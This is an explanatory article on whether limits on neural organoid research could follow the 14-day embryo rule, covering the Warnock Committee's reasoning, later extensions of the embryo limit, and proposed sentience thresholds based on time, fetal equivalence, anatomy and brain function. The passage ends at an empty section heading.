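# Limits on neural organoid culture modeled on the embryo 14-day rule

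## What is the 14-day rule, and why was it relaxed?

The 14-day rule bars researchers from culturing a human embryo past 14 days after fertilisation, or past the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The primitive streak is a band of cells that appears at about day 14 or 15, shortly before the nervous system begins to form. Many countries have written the rule into law, and elsewhere scientists follow it as a professional norm. It is a fixed limit (ethicists also say "bright line"), meaning it sets one point at which research must stop or change.

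Neural organoids have no such limit. A neural organoid is a small three-dimensional culture, grown from human stem cells, that models part of the brain or nervous system. The main ethical worry is that these cultures could become sentient, or able to have feelings such as pain or pleasure. Nobody can say with confidence when human neural tissue in a dish might begin to feel something, if it ever does. Embryo law is a natural place to look for a model because its drafters also faced living human material in a dish, no agreement on its moral standing and a worry about pain, and they found a rule under which research went ahead for decades. The question is a practical one in the UK, where a new alliance plans to write best-practice guidance on organoids, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' October 2026 announcement, *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*.

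### How the Warnock Committee arrived at day 14

*How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (Chan, 2018) traces the rule to a 1979 report by the Ethics Advisory Board of the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare and the 1984 report of a British committee of inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The UK government had set up the Warnock Committee in 1982, four years after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, to advise on whether to permit IVF and how to regulate it. Parliament put the committee's limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, making it a crime in the UK to culture a human embryo past day 14, while in the US the limit stayed a guideline.

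The committee could not settle the disagreement over the embryo's moral status. Some people held that an embryo has full moral status from conception. Others thought that its status grows as it develops, or depends on capacities that no early embryo has. Chan notes that the committee declined to decide whether the embryo is morally a person. Instead, it gave the embryo a "special status" that allowed some research under strict controls. Not all members accepted this position. Aach, Lunshof and colleagues (2017), in *Addressing the ethical issues raised by synthetic human entities with embryo-like features*, point to a formal expression of dissent in the report.

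The committee needed a stopping point for any research it allowed, and it based that point on when an embryo might feel pain. Aach and colleagues quote the report on a "strictly utilitarian view". On that view, an experiment is ethical if its benefits outweigh its harms, so how an embryo is treated does not matter while it cannot feel pain. This does not set a specific day, and the committee could have drawn its line anywhere between the first neural development and the first working neural activity. It cautiously started from the beginning of neural development, at about day 17, and subtracted "a few days" so that there would be no possibility of pain.

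Subtracting a few days from day 17 does not give exactly day 14, but a separate argument about individuality pointed to the same period. An embryo can still split into twins until roughly the time the primitive streak forms, so on this argument there is not yet a definite individual who could be wronged. The report describes the streak as "the beginning of individual development". Day 14 therefore came before the nervous system and at about the end of twinning, so people concerned about either could accept the same limit.

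Chan adds a caution relevant to anyone copying the rule. These arguments offered assurance that there was no identifiable being to be concerned about before day 14, but they did not imply that one exists on day 15. The committee set the limit at a point where it could be confident that no such being existed yet, so it never had to work out when one begins to exist.

Warnock explained that the limit is a count of days because law needs certainty, in an article that the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, published to mark the 2017 New Year Honours. If the committee had chosen a stage of development, a researcher accused of keeping an embryo too long could have replied that the embryo was developing unusually slowly, and each case would have needed its own expert investigation. "But everyone can count up to 14," she wrote, and everyone can keep records. This appears to be the earliest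 printed version of the remark, which she repeated a year later in BioNews' *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14-day rule*. She was writing more than thirty years after the 1984 report, so the article is better evidence of how she, as chair, remembered the committee's reasoning than of what the committee wrote. Warnock also conceded that the number was partly arbitrary and could have been slightly different. In the interview, she credited the definite number with getting the proposal through Parliament.

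The rule also includes a test of stage, since an experiment must end early if the primitive streak appears before day 14. But "whichever comes first" means the test can only shorten the time allowed. A slow embryo gains no extra days, so researchers cannot use the defence that Warnock feared.

For its first decades, the 14-day rule barely restricted researchers, because no one could keep an embryo alive that long. Warnock recalled that before 2016 nobody had kept one alive in the laboratory for more than nine days, and that three to five days was usual. An embryo attaches to the uterus at about day 7, and Center for Genetics and Society's *Why this lab-grown human embryo has reignited an old ethical debate*, a reposted news report from 2016, describes that point as an almost insurmountable barrier for embryo culture. The rule's long record of compliance is therefore weak evidence that a fixed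 limit will hold once scientists have a reason to cross it.

### The 2016 cultures and the call to revisit the rule

That reason came in 2016, when two teams grew human embryos well past the implantation stage. One team was in the UK, and the other, in the US, included the biologist Ali Brivanlou of the Rockefeller University. Scientific American's *Limit on Lab-Grown Human Embryos Dropped by Stem Cell Body*, a reprint of a 2021 news story from *Nature*, gives up to 13 days for both teams, while Chan writes that they stopped at 13 or 14. Both teams ended their experiments to respect the rule, which was a criminal statute in the UK but only a norm in the US. In CASW's *When science outpaces bioethics, public engagement can help*, Brivanlou described stopping as "one of the toughest decisions I have made in my life".

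The extra week allowed the US team to find a tissue in the human embryo, the yolk sac trophectoderm. Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* that nobody could have predicted this tissue from work on mice. They add that other laboratories have since kept monkey embryos alive for up to 21 days, which suggests that human embryos could also be kept alive longer.

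A proposal to re-examine the rule accompanied the new results. In *Embryology policy* (2016), a comment published in *Nature* on 12 May, bioethicist Insoo Hyun, research administrator Amy Wilkerson of Brivanlou's university, and bioethicist Josephine Johnston of the Hastings Center argued that the rule was a policy tool. It made room for research while showing respect for diverse moral views, and was never meant to mark when an embryo acquires moral status. The Hastings Center's *Call to Revisit a Line in the Sand Limiting Human Embryo Research* quotes their argument that either a total ban or a complete absence of restrictions "would not have made for good public policy in a pluralistic society". They thought it sensible to ask again what the rule was for because research had now reached its limit. Johnston said that re-examining the rule need not lead to overturning it.

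The history supports their reading of the rule as a compromise, which Chan shares. It is less clear what this implies for changing the rule. If the 14-day limit is a negotiated settlement, it can change when circumstances do, since no moral fact fixes it at day 14. But everyone who accepted the settlement, even reluctantly, should have a say in changing it, so scientists cannot reasonably renegotiate it among themselves.

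Warnock saw this problem but opposed changing the limit for the time being. She believed the scientists who told her that two or three more days would teach them a surprising amount. But opponents of embryo research had long warned of a slippery slope, and they could now argue that the rule had survived only because nobody had the technique to break it. She thought that blocking such a slope required "a fixed and invariable obstacle". She said that her timidity, as she called it, had everything to do with politics, and that she was not proud of it.

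### What the ISSCR changed in 2021

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional society, was the first body to relax the rule. In the 2016 edition of its guidelines, category 2 covered research that needed special review, and category 3 covered prohibited research, including the culture of human embryos past 14 days or the formation of the primitive streak.

The edition of May 2021 split category 3 in two. Category 3A covers research that the society does not currently permit because it is unsafe or raises unresolved ethical issues, such as using eggs or sperm made from stem cells for reproduction. Category 3B covers research that it rules out altogether, such as putting a human embryo into an animal's uterus. Culture past 14 days is in neither. Clark and colleagues, who wrote up the reasoning of the working group responsible, explain that a committee may now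 consider it under category 2, and they attach conditions:

- There must be broad public support within the jurisdiction, following a public conversation about the science and the ethics.
- Local law and policy must permit the research.
- Reviewers must ask whether the scientific aim justifies the extra time, and must hold the number of embryos to the minimum.

The ISSCR replaced the ban with case-by-case review, in which a committee decides how far each project may go. Many newspapers reported that the ISSCR had scrapped the rule, but *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, a law-journal article, says the headlines "weren't entirely right". The 2021 guidelines made no legal difference in the UK, Canada, South Korea and the other countries where a statute sets the limit, because a society's guidelines cannot override an act of parliament. The change mattered more in places without such a statute. Johnston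 told *Nature* that review committees and private funders in the US often turn to the ISSCR's guidelines because no similar document is regularly updated.

Clark and colleagues give several reasons for relaxing the rule. Scientists know little about what happens between the second and fourth weeks, when many pregnancies fail. Some heart malformations and neural tube defects begin in this period, and studying them would require culturing embryos to around day 26 to 30. Researchers also want to compare real embryos with embryo models, which they grow from stem cells to imitate an embryo. They cannot tell how accurate the models are without that comparison, which requires embryos older than the rule allows. The group worried that a blanket prohibition could hold back important work, and it did not want to wait for the next revision of the ISSCR guidelines, which are updated only about every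 five years.

Most members of the working group favoured extending the limit and some dissented, but all of them eventually agreed to remove culture past 14 days from the prohibited list. The case for keeping the limit was that researchers had only just gained access to the second week of development and still had much to learn from it, and that they owed the public an account of what the original compromise had achieved before asking for a new one. The group included Brivanlou, who had had to stop the 2016 experiment because of the limit. This gave him a possible interest in the outcome, but it does not make the group's arguments wrong.

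A month later, Johnston, Baylis and Greely (2021) objected in *ISSCR*, a letter to *Nature*, that the society had dropped one limit without proposing another, so its guidelines no longer ruled out research on embryos in the laboratory at any stage. The three disagreed about the ethics of embryo research, but they agreed that an embryo at some point reaches a stage at which nobody should experiment on it, and that scientists need to say so publicly even if they cannot agree on when. Johnston had co-written the 2016 call to revisit the rule. The two positions are consistent, because a person can question where a limit falls without wanting it removed. Chan had already suggested in 2018 that having some limit mattered more than exactly where it fell.

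Robin Lovell-Badge, the biologist who chaired the ISSCR's steering committee, expected review to become tougher the longer a researcher wanted to culture an embryo, and told *Nature* that "we're not simply giving green lights". Aryeh Warmflash, a stem-cell biologist outside the committee, thought it wise to avoid "another 'X-day' rule" but wanted more guidance on how reviewers should weigh benefits against ethical concerns. Neither reply fully answers the letter's complaint, because a review that gets steadily tougher still has no point at which a proposal must be refused, and the public can't check it by counting days.

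Kirstin Matthews, a policy scholar at Rice University, criticized the process, saying that the ISSCR should have involved the public while it was considering the changes. Lovell-Badge acknowledged that it had not, citing cost and time. The 1979 US board, by contrast, had sent out thousands of public notices. It is somewhat awkward that the ISSCR makes public support a condition of each future experiment but did not seek it for the change itself.

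### Where the law stands in late 2026

The ISSCR has not restored a limit. Its August 2025 update revised only the section on embryo models and left all other sections, including those on embryo culture and organoids, as they were in 2021 (ISSCR, 2025).

In the UK, there is pressure for a longer legal limit. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator that the Warnock Committee had recommended, took up the question in November 2024. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024) describes a proposal to let researchers apply, case by case, to go past day 14, with an absolute maximum of 28 days. The HFEA thus kept a fixed limit, which the ISSCR had dropped, and combined it with committee review. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, confirmed that Parliament would also have to remove or change the wording on the primitive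 streak, which would otherwise still end every experiment at about day 14.

Merron (2025) said in a written parliamentary answer of July 2025, *Human Embryo Experiments*, that the health department had "no current plans" to extend the limit. Calls for a change continued. BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations* mentions a "roadmap" to 28 days proposed by an international group of experts. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a speaker asked for a provision that would allow for a possible extension (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

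The newest proposal, a 30-day limit, goes slightly further. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, recommended it in December 2026 after a public dialogue that included a citizens' summit of about 110 people. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, dated 8 December, collects responses. Lovell-Badge welcomed the proposal, on condition of robust oversight. Norah Fogarty of King's College London argued that the public supports research into miscarriage and congenital conditions, and that scientists can deliver it only by studying the stages at which those problems arise. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, was unpersuaded. She pointed out that the public heard about the benefits from scientists, who stand to gain most directly from the change. She also wondered whether the rule had ever been a moral constraint,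 since it forbade nothing feasible for decades and came under attack as soon as it did.

Extending the limit to 28 or 30 days would also remove the guarantee that the embryo has no neural tissue. At day 14 it has none, so the question of pain does not arise. By day 28 neural development has been under way for about eleven days, and ruling out pain means arguing that the tissue cannot yet produce it. The Warnock Committee could have made that argument in 1984 but chose the safer limit. Under current UK law, a researcher who keeps a human embryo alive to day 15 still commits a crime.

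## Could a limit for neural organoids be set by time, maturity or features?

The 14-day rule works for embryos because they all develop along the same path, so a day-14 limit ends culture before any neural tissue forms. Neural organoids do not follow that path, so a regulator who wants a comparable limit has to decide whether to measure the age of the culture, the maturity of its tissue, or the presence of particular structures and activity.

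### Counting days

In 2017, Aach and colleagues explained why the primitive streak is a poor stopping point for engineered tissue. They began with an experiment by Warmflash's team, which confined human stem cells to small colonies of a set size and shape and treated them with a signalling protein. The cells formed a primitive streak, but it was circular like the colony, whereas an embryo's is a line. The experiment did not break the 14-day rule because the colonies were clearly not intact embryos.

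A rule to stop at the primitive streak would never take effect in tissue that forms a nervous system without one. A researcher could make such tissue by turning stem cells into the embryo's three basic cell layers, printing them in a suitable arrangement and letting neural development begin. Choosing a later stage as the limit would not help, since engineers could skip that one too. Aach and colleagues compare the existing rule to a stop sign on a highway, which has no effect on vehicles that go off-road. They instead propose "perimeter fences", which are limits tied directly to the features that cause moral concern, such as working pain circuitry.

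As evidence that human tissue is this flexible, they cite brain organoids, which already modelled several brain regions, and an experiment of their own. In 2011 they injected human stem cells into mouse embryos from which they had removed the living cells, hoping to grow many tissues at once. They then realised that success might produce a rudimentary brain nourished by a beating heart, and asked their institution's oversight committee for advice. The committee found that the work broke no existing guideline. The researchers later abandoned the experiment, largely because they could not get nutrients into the tissue.

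A different problem with counting days is deciding when to start. For an embryo, the count starts at fertilisation. An organoid grows from stem cells, which may come from an adult donor's blood, so the laboratory chooses which step is day zero. A regulator could settle this by convention, for example by counting from the day researchers first steer the cells towards neural tissue. Warnock preferred a number because everyone can count, and that reason would still hold. But a 14-day limit would end most organoid research, because scientists typically culture organoids for a few months, according to Scientific American's *‘Mini brains’ kept alive for years appear to age like real brains*. A workable limit would have to be much longer, and regulators would need some reason to think it matched a change in the tissue.

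The best evidence on that point comes from a study that Irene Faravelli, Noelia Antón-Bolaños and colleagues published in *Nature* in August 2026. In Paola Arlotta's Harvard laboratory, they grew organoids of the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, for more than five years. The previous record was 694 days. Harvard FAS's *Lab-grown brain ‘organoids’ set longevity record* reports that the team measured gene activity in individual cells from 34 organoids, at eight time points between six months and five years. Including earlier data, they had nearly 425,000 cells from 110 organoids. They also tracked DNA methylation, the chemical tags that accumulate on DNA in a known order as the brain develops. Models trained on human tissue used these tags to estimate the organoids' ages, and NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026) reports that the estimates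 matched their real ages. After about a year, the organoids showed features that normally emerge only after birth, according to UMC Utrecht's *Brain organoids survive and mature for over 5 years years*.

The neurons did less well than these measures suggest. The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule* notes that neuronal signals began to decline at around one year. The team therefore moved another set of organoids, at 70 days old, into a medium that supports electrical activity. After a year, every organoid in the new medium showed vigorous bursts of activity, and none in the ordinary medium did. The recordings cover two years, not five. Alysson Muotri, an organoid researcher at the University of California, San Diego, who was not part of the study, told The Transmitter that gene activity does not always reflect which proteins a cell makes and that protein counts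 would be a better measure of ageing.

The researchers also mixed progenitors (the cells that produce neurons) from nine-month-old organoids with progenitors from 15-day-old ones. The young cells started at the beginning of the usual developmental sequence, but the old cells skipped the early steps and within two weeks made cell types that normally appear at about two months. The team describes this as a "memory" of development, meaning that a cell's past affects what it does next, not that the cell remembers an experience.

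These results support a time limit in one respect, because calendar age is a fair guide to the maturity of the cells in an undisturbed culture of this kind. But the mixed culture has no single age, since some of its cells are nine months old and others 15 days. Arlotta also wants to reach late stages of development without waiting years. If her laboratory succeeds, a limit in days will allow far more mature tissue than it did when the regulator set it. A regulator could adjust the limit for each new method, but would then in effect be regulating maturity.

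Even with mature cells, an organoid is not a mature brain. The five-year organoids were the size of a peppercorn and had incomplete cortical layering, with no blood vessels, large-scale architecture or sensory input. Arlotta told Scientific American that researchers consider it "highly, highly, highly unlikely" that organoids are even faintly conscious, but that they should re-examine the question as the systems grow more complex.

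### Comparing organoids with the fetal brain

Maturity is the basis of the best-known proposal for a threshold. Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, use fetal equivalence, which means judging an organoid by the stage of fetal brain development that it resembles. Until an organoid resembles the brain of a fetus at 20 weeks, they would apply only the existing rules for stem cells and human tissue. From that point on, researchers should treat it as possibly conscious and meet six conditions:

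- The research must be important enough to outweigh its costs, including harm to the organoids.
- Non-conscious organoids or other non-sentient material could not answer the question.
- Researchers use the minimum number of organoids.
- The organoids have no greater capacity for suffering than the research needs.
- The design minimises possible suffering.
- Researchers do not inflict severe long-term suffering unless a critically important purpose requires it.

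Research may continue past the threshold under conditions adapted from principles of animal research. Koplin and Savulescu argue that consciousness alone does not rule out harmful experiments, since most people accept some that harm mice. They add another tier for organoids that might develop advanced cognitive abilities by interacting with their surroundings. Researchers would have to screen these organoids for such abilities and meet any needs that came with them.

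The 20-week figure includes a safety margin. Koplin and Savulescu cite estimates that consciousness begins at around 25 weeks of gestation and pain at around 30, but think these are too uncertain to rule out 20 weeks. (Gestational age is counted from the last menstrual period, about two weeks before fertilisation.) Some newer estimates suggest the margin is ample. In *When to create embryos or organoids for research*, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Earp (2025) consider consciousness unlikely before 24 weeks, roughly when fibres from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays sensory signals, connect to the cortex. They put conscious pain at 28 weeks or later, and note that synchronised activity between the thalamus and cortex peaks at 29 to 31 weeks.

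Other researchers think sentience could begin much earlier. Derbyshire and Bockmann proposed in 2020 that caution requires treating a fetus as potentially sentient from 12 weeks, when the first thalamic fibres reach the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the developing cortex. Birch and Browning (2021), in *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, cite this estimate to dispute Koplin and Savulescu's claim to err on the side of generosity. Even if 12 weeks is too early, a safety margin should cover the serious estimates, and Koplin and Savulescu's does not cover this one.

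Even a settled fetal date would be hard to apply, because an organoid does not develop as a whole fetal brain does. In a fetus, gene activity, anatomy, connections and electrical activity advance more or less together. In an organoid they come apart:

- By gene activity and methylation, the Harvard organoids passed the fetal period altogether after about a year.
- By anatomy, they never came to resemble a 20-week brain. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe organoids in general as developing irregularly, without the precise layers of a real cortex.
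- Electrical activity gives another answer. In a 2019 study, Muotri's group trained a statistical model to estimate the age of preterm infants from their brain waves. The model could then estimate the age of organoids older than 25 weeks with better-than-chance accuracy, though the correlation was only moderate and similar rhythms do not make the two equivalent.

Better organoids may make the mismatch more confusing. The Transmitter's *Polarized cortical organoids mimic brain’s regional layout* (2026) describes cultures whose gene activity varies from front to back as it does in the fetal brain during the second trimester, which includes week 20. By that measure they are near the threshold, even if they lack other features.

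The mismatch matters most for the thalamus. The 24-week estimate is for when thalamic fibres reach the cortex. An organoid made only of cortex has no thalamus, so this never happens, however old the organoid gets. An assembloid, a culture made by joining two or more organoids, could have such a connection within months if researchers joined cortex to thalamus. A limit based on fetal equivalence could therefore restrict the cortex-only organoid but not the assembloid, which is the riskier of the two.

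Koplin and Savulescu reasonably defend their threshold, which they call "coarse-grained", as one to use until something better exists. Wrongly placing an organoid below the threshold is also worse than wrongly placing it above, because it leaves the organoid with no protection rather than adding extra review. Birch and Browning would drop the fetal comparison and look for signs of sentience in the organoids themselves, because they consider it a mistake to use highly uncertain estimates about fetuses as a guide to organoids.

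### Looking for structures and activity

Size is the simplest feature to measure, but it is a bad guide to sentience because what matters is what the neurons are doing. Birch (2024) points out in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* that bees have about a million neurons and may well be sentient, and that some organoids are already about that size. The human cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has around 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, yet people born without a cerebellum have problems with movement and otherwise develop fairly normally.

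Animal researchers usually look for sentience in behaviour, such as an injured animal learning to give itself painkillers. Most organoids have no senses or muscles, so Birch and Browning turn to anatomy. They propose precautions once an organoid contains structures or mechanisms that at least one serious theory treats as sufficient for conscious experience. They list three warning signs: a discernible midbrain, thalamus or cortical subplate. The midbrain is the top of the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. They would regulate an organoid with any of these under the law on animal experiments, which in the UK is the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986. Researchers would need ethical review and would have to weigh harms against benefits.

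The list is easy for an inspector to check, but it fits the principle imperfectly. Some theories do hold that the midbrain can support experience by itself. In other theories, the thalamus matters because of its connections with the cortex, so thalamic tissue alone would trigger the precautions without being sufficient for experience. Still other theories locate consciousness in local activity in one part of the cortex. On those theories, a cortical organoid with the right activity might satisfy the principle while showing none of the three signs.

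Another concern, raised by Zilio and Lavazza, is that a precautionary principle based on consciousness alone could overestimate the moral status of organoids. Browning and Veit, in *Regulating Possibly Sentient Human Cerebral Organoids*, reply that protection should be proportionate, so a minimally conscious organoid would get minimal protection, and that rules for organoids imply nothing about unconscious human patients. This answers the concern in principle, but applying it requires estimating how rich an organoid's experience is, and there is no agreed method for that.

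Birch later proposed a brainstem rule that depends on how a structure functions, not just whether it is present. He calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if there is enough evidence to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. Under the rule, an organoid becomes a sentience candidate once it has a working brainstem, including a midbrain, that controls its arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. The organoid might develop the brainstem itself or be connected to one from an animal. An artificial device that does the same job also counts, and the organoid's size doesn't matter.

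The argument starts from brain death, because theorists who disagree about where consciousness arises agree that a person whose brainstem has irreversibly stopped working is not sentient. Midbrain-centred theories hold that the brainstem generates basic feeling. Cortex-centred theories hold that it activates the cortex but does not itself produce experience. An organoid with a working brainstem would have what midbrain-centred theories consider sufficient for sentience, and Birch thinks these theories are credible enough that even people who doubt them should accept precautions.

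The midbrain view has new defenders. *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness* (Dolan, 2026) describes two neuroscientists who place raw consciousness in the brainstem, partly because stimulating the cortex can make people see light or hear sounds but almost never causes pain. This evidence is suggestive at most, because pain might depend on a pattern of cortical activity that stimulating one spot does not reproduce.

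Birch proposes two responses to an organoid that meets the brainstem rule, and leaves the choice between them to public debate. Governments could ban the creation of that type of organoid, temporarily or indefinitely, without restricting simpler ones. Or they could allow the research under a licensing system like the one for animals, in which scientists must show why a simpler organoid would not do. He favours comparing the options fairly, because a ban on possibly sentient organoids could push researchers back to mice, which are certainly sentient.

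Cortex-centred theories create the main difficulty for the rule, because if the brainstem only activates the cortex, something else might do so instead. The Harvard medium produced sustained bursts of activity in cortical tissue that had no brainstem, though these bursts are very far from waking brain activity. Birch's allowance for artificial substitutes covers only those that regulate arousal and lead to sleep-wake cycles, so it would not cover a cortex that was always active.

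He accepts this, and presents the brainstem rule as a sufficient condition for precautions, not a necessary one. An organoid that doesn't meet it isn't necessarily safe. The 14-day rule is almost the reverse, because it marks out a safe period without implying that concern begins on day 15. Under the brainstem rule, researchers who want to know what they may do without worry would need a second test.

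A limit might be based on a measure of brain function. Koplin and Savulescu suggest stimulating the tissue with a magnetic pulse and recording how complex its electrical response is, an idea that comes from work on patients who cannot communicate. The response has low complexity if it dies away locally or spreads as one uniform wave, and high complexity if it spreads widely and differs from place to place. Complexity might track the degree of consciousness, and a measure of function could apply to any culture, whatever its age or parts.

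Such a measure would be hard to validate in organoids. In people, researchers can check it against what volunteers report after waking, dreaming or anaesthesia. Organoids cannot report anything, and none are already known to be conscious, so researchers have no reference group for calibrating a threshold. A threshold from the adult brain may mean little in a few millimetres of tissue. Theories of consciousness cannot replace this validation, because the biological basis of consciousness remains "a substantial challenge" for science, as Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth write in *Consciousness science* (2025).

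In November 2026, the neuroscientists Lucia Melloni and Stanislas Dehaene proposed an experimental framework for investigating consciousness in organoids, according to *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* (Weiler 2026). Melloni does not think that present organoids are conscious, but wants tests ready before the technology advances further. Dehaene's theory gives a central role to the cortex, so interest in testing extends beyond people who favour midbrain theories of consciousness.

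### Three hypothetical cultures

The table below applies each limit to three invented cultures. The first is a five-year-old cortical organoid with the molecular profile that the Harvard team found. The second is a four-month-old assembloid in which cortex and thalamus have formed working connections. The third is an assembloid of the same age with a brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. Joined cultures already exist. *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish* (Starr, 2026) reports that three connected organoids learned something that others could not. The one-year time limit is arbitrary and chosen for illustration.

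A one-year limit stops the old cortical organoid and permits the assembloid with a working brainstem, even though the assembloid is the only one of the three that Birch's brainstem rule identifies as a sentience candidate.

**Hypothetical example: what each limit would imply**

| Limit | Cortical organoid, five years | Cortex–thalamus assembloid, four months | Assembloid with working brainstem, four months |
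|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the primitive streak | Never triggered | Never triggered | Never triggered |
| Stop after one year | Research must stop | Research may continue | Research may continue |
| Resemblance to a 20-week fetal brain (Koplin and Savulescu) | Past the threshold by gene activity and methylation, short of it by anatomy | Borderline by age, since a few months' growth roughly matches the second trimester; unclear by anatomy | Borderline by age; unclear by anatomy |
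| Midbrain, thalamus or subplate (Birch and Browning) | No precautions, unless the tissue has a subplate | Precautions, because of the thalamus | Precautions, because of the midbrain |
| Brainstem rule (Birch) | Not met, which does not show that it is safe | Not met, which does not show that it is safe | Met, so a ban or ethical review is due for consideration |
| Complexity of the evoked response | Measurable in principle, but with no validated threshold | Measurable in principle, but with no validated threshold | Measurable in principle, but with no validated threshold |

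## Does a fixed limit suit sentience that may emerge gradually?

Sentience may come in degrees, and nobody knows when it begins. These are separate problems for a fixed limit on organoids, because a gradual change can be easy to observe and a sudden one can happen without anyone being able to tell when. People often treat them as one problem when they object that sentience probably does not begin at a single moment, so no single day or stage can be the right place to stop.

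Organoids probably present both problems, and the two also need different remedies. If sentience comes in degrees and scientists could measure it, protection could increase with it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues treat moral status this way, as something a being can have in part, in proportion to capacities such as consciousness. If nobody knows when sentience begins, the remedy is a safety margin or better evidence.

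### What a line can claim

Gradual emergence undermines a limit meant to mark the start of moral status, because if sentience has no first moment, any date is falsely precise. A precautionary limit, such as the 14-day rule, is set before the earliest point at which sentience could plausibly begin, so it suits either sudden or gradual emergence. Porsdam Mann and colleagues think that consciousness probably emerges gradually, and conclude that a cautious threshold should come earlier, not that there should be none.

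A precautionary limit needs a known stage before which sentience is not a serious possibility, and embryos have one. Porsdam Mann and colleagues date the first working neural pathways to about 8 weeks of gestation, when sensitivity to touch begins. That is roughly 42 days after fertilisation, so even the proposed 30-day limit would end research about 12 days earlier. They also warn against overconfidence, noting that doctors once believed newborn babies felt no pain.

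Such a limit is much harder to find for neural organoids. The embryo limit rules out any neural tissue, and neural organoids are made of it, so the same test would ban the whole field. Prohibiting electrical activity would ban much of it too, because organoids form networks that fire spontaneously. Any usable limit has to depend on some later feature, and theories of consciousness differ on which features matter.

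The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), the report of a November 2025 international meeting in California, lists reasons to think that current organoids are not conscious. They lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that many scientists consider essential to consciousness in mammals. Unless transplanted, they also have no sense organs, muscles or internal environment to regulate. A regulator could base a limit on these missing parts, but researchers are already supplying some of them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, published in May 2026, describes an assembloid that joins sensory, spinal, thalamic and cortical tissue to study how signals about touch and pain reach the brain. In another assembloid, stimulating the cortical tissue made muscle tissue twitch. These results are not evidence of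 feeling, but they make the list less reassuring.

### The case for a limit that anyone can check

Chan argues that a limit on embryo research should remain a count of days, even if legislators change the number, partly because, as Warnock pointed out, everyone can count. An embryologist can recognise a primitive streak, but it means little to most people. If the law depended on the appearance of "morally significant features", the scientists running the experiment would largely decide whether they had reached the limit, and Chan doubts that this would reassure the public. Such a law would also give scientists less security than a count of days, which tells them in advance what they may do. If culture had to stop before some feature appeared, researchers might learn where the limit was only after they had passed it.

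These are good reasons to count days when the count tracks something that matters, but in organoids it mostly does not. A limit in days would be easy to enforce but only loosely related to sentience, while a limit based on an organoid's features would be more closely related to it but would have the problems that Chan describes.

Chan also argues that the law treats human embryos differently because of their place in society, more than because of anything they can feel. If an embryo could feel pain, Chan says, it would be wrong to make it suffer, but not necessarily wrong to do research on it, and rules on animal research already deal with suffering. Sentience is the main worry for organoids, so Chan's reasoning would seem to put a sentient organoid under something like animal-research law, as Birch and Browning propose, without a fixed stopping point.

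The exception would be if the public came to see organoids as special, as many people see embryos. A little evidence suggests that some people might. The Nuffield Council cites a US study in which some participants felt that a metaphysical "connection" remained between donors and the organoids grown from their cells.

### The case against, and the slippery slope

Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that the 14-day rule fits neither of the main views about moral status. If an embryo matters because it is human, or because of what it could become, then it matters from the start, and even two weeks of experiments are unjustified. If it matters because of its present capacities, day 14 is months too early, and the rule blocks valuable research without protecting anyone. They also reject the argument that an embryo lacks moral status while it can still split into twins, on the grounds that adults'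 moral status would not change if they could divide in two.

This criticism of the reasoning behind day 14 is persuasive, but it is weaker when applied to the policy, because a compromise between two camps will usually fit neither camp's principles. Porsdam Mann and colleagues partly allow for this by asking for a more principled approach or, "failing that", a revision of the compromise.

Their argument still allows for fixed limits. They suggest a threshold well before 28 weeks for people who judge embryos by their capacities, but don't choose a week. For people who reject embryo research altogether, they recommend developing organoids under "clear upper bounds on organoid sophistication", but they don't address the difficult question of what those bounds would be.

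Opponents of embryo research worry instead about a slippery slope, a concern that also made Warnock cautious about changing the limit. Chan replies that extending the limit once does not show that further extensions will follow. While the limit stands, people can study what lies beyond it before deciding whether to move it. Chan also thinks that some changes ought to lead to others, citing votes for women and same-sex marriage, which most people now count as moral progress.

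The fence analogy is a better argument than the examples of past reforms. Those reforms gave rights to people who lacked them, whereas a later limit on embryo research removes a protection, so opponents have little reason to find the comparison reassuring. Chan acknowledges that moving the limit could damage public confidence, because defenders of embryo research have often cited the limit as a safeguard.

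Organoid research has no fixed limit. Laboratories make cultures that are older, larger or better connected than the last ones without anyone having to decide whether the field should go further. It is also hard to tell how far the field has gone. One Asilomar working group reported, "We don't know how much neural organoid research is being done." The slippery-slope worry is therefore stronger for organoids than for embryos, where each extension of the limit requires a public decision.

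### Lines that trigger review

A limit can require researchers to obtain extra review before they continue, instead of ending the research. This is roughly how Koplin and Savulescu's 20-week threshold and Birch and Browning's anatomical warning signs would work. The main advantage is that a review point set too early only takes up some of a committee's time, whereas a stopping point set too early ends useful research. A regulator can therefore set a review point early, on weaker evidence than a ban would need. It can also set several in a row with stricter conditions at each, which suits a capacity that may develop by degrees.

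Review alone never has to end in a refusal, a disadvantage that Johnston, Baylis and Greely saw in the ISSCR's new policy on embryos. A regulator could add a final limit, as the HFEA proposed for embryos, but someone would again have to decide where to set it for organoids.

### What official bodies have chosen

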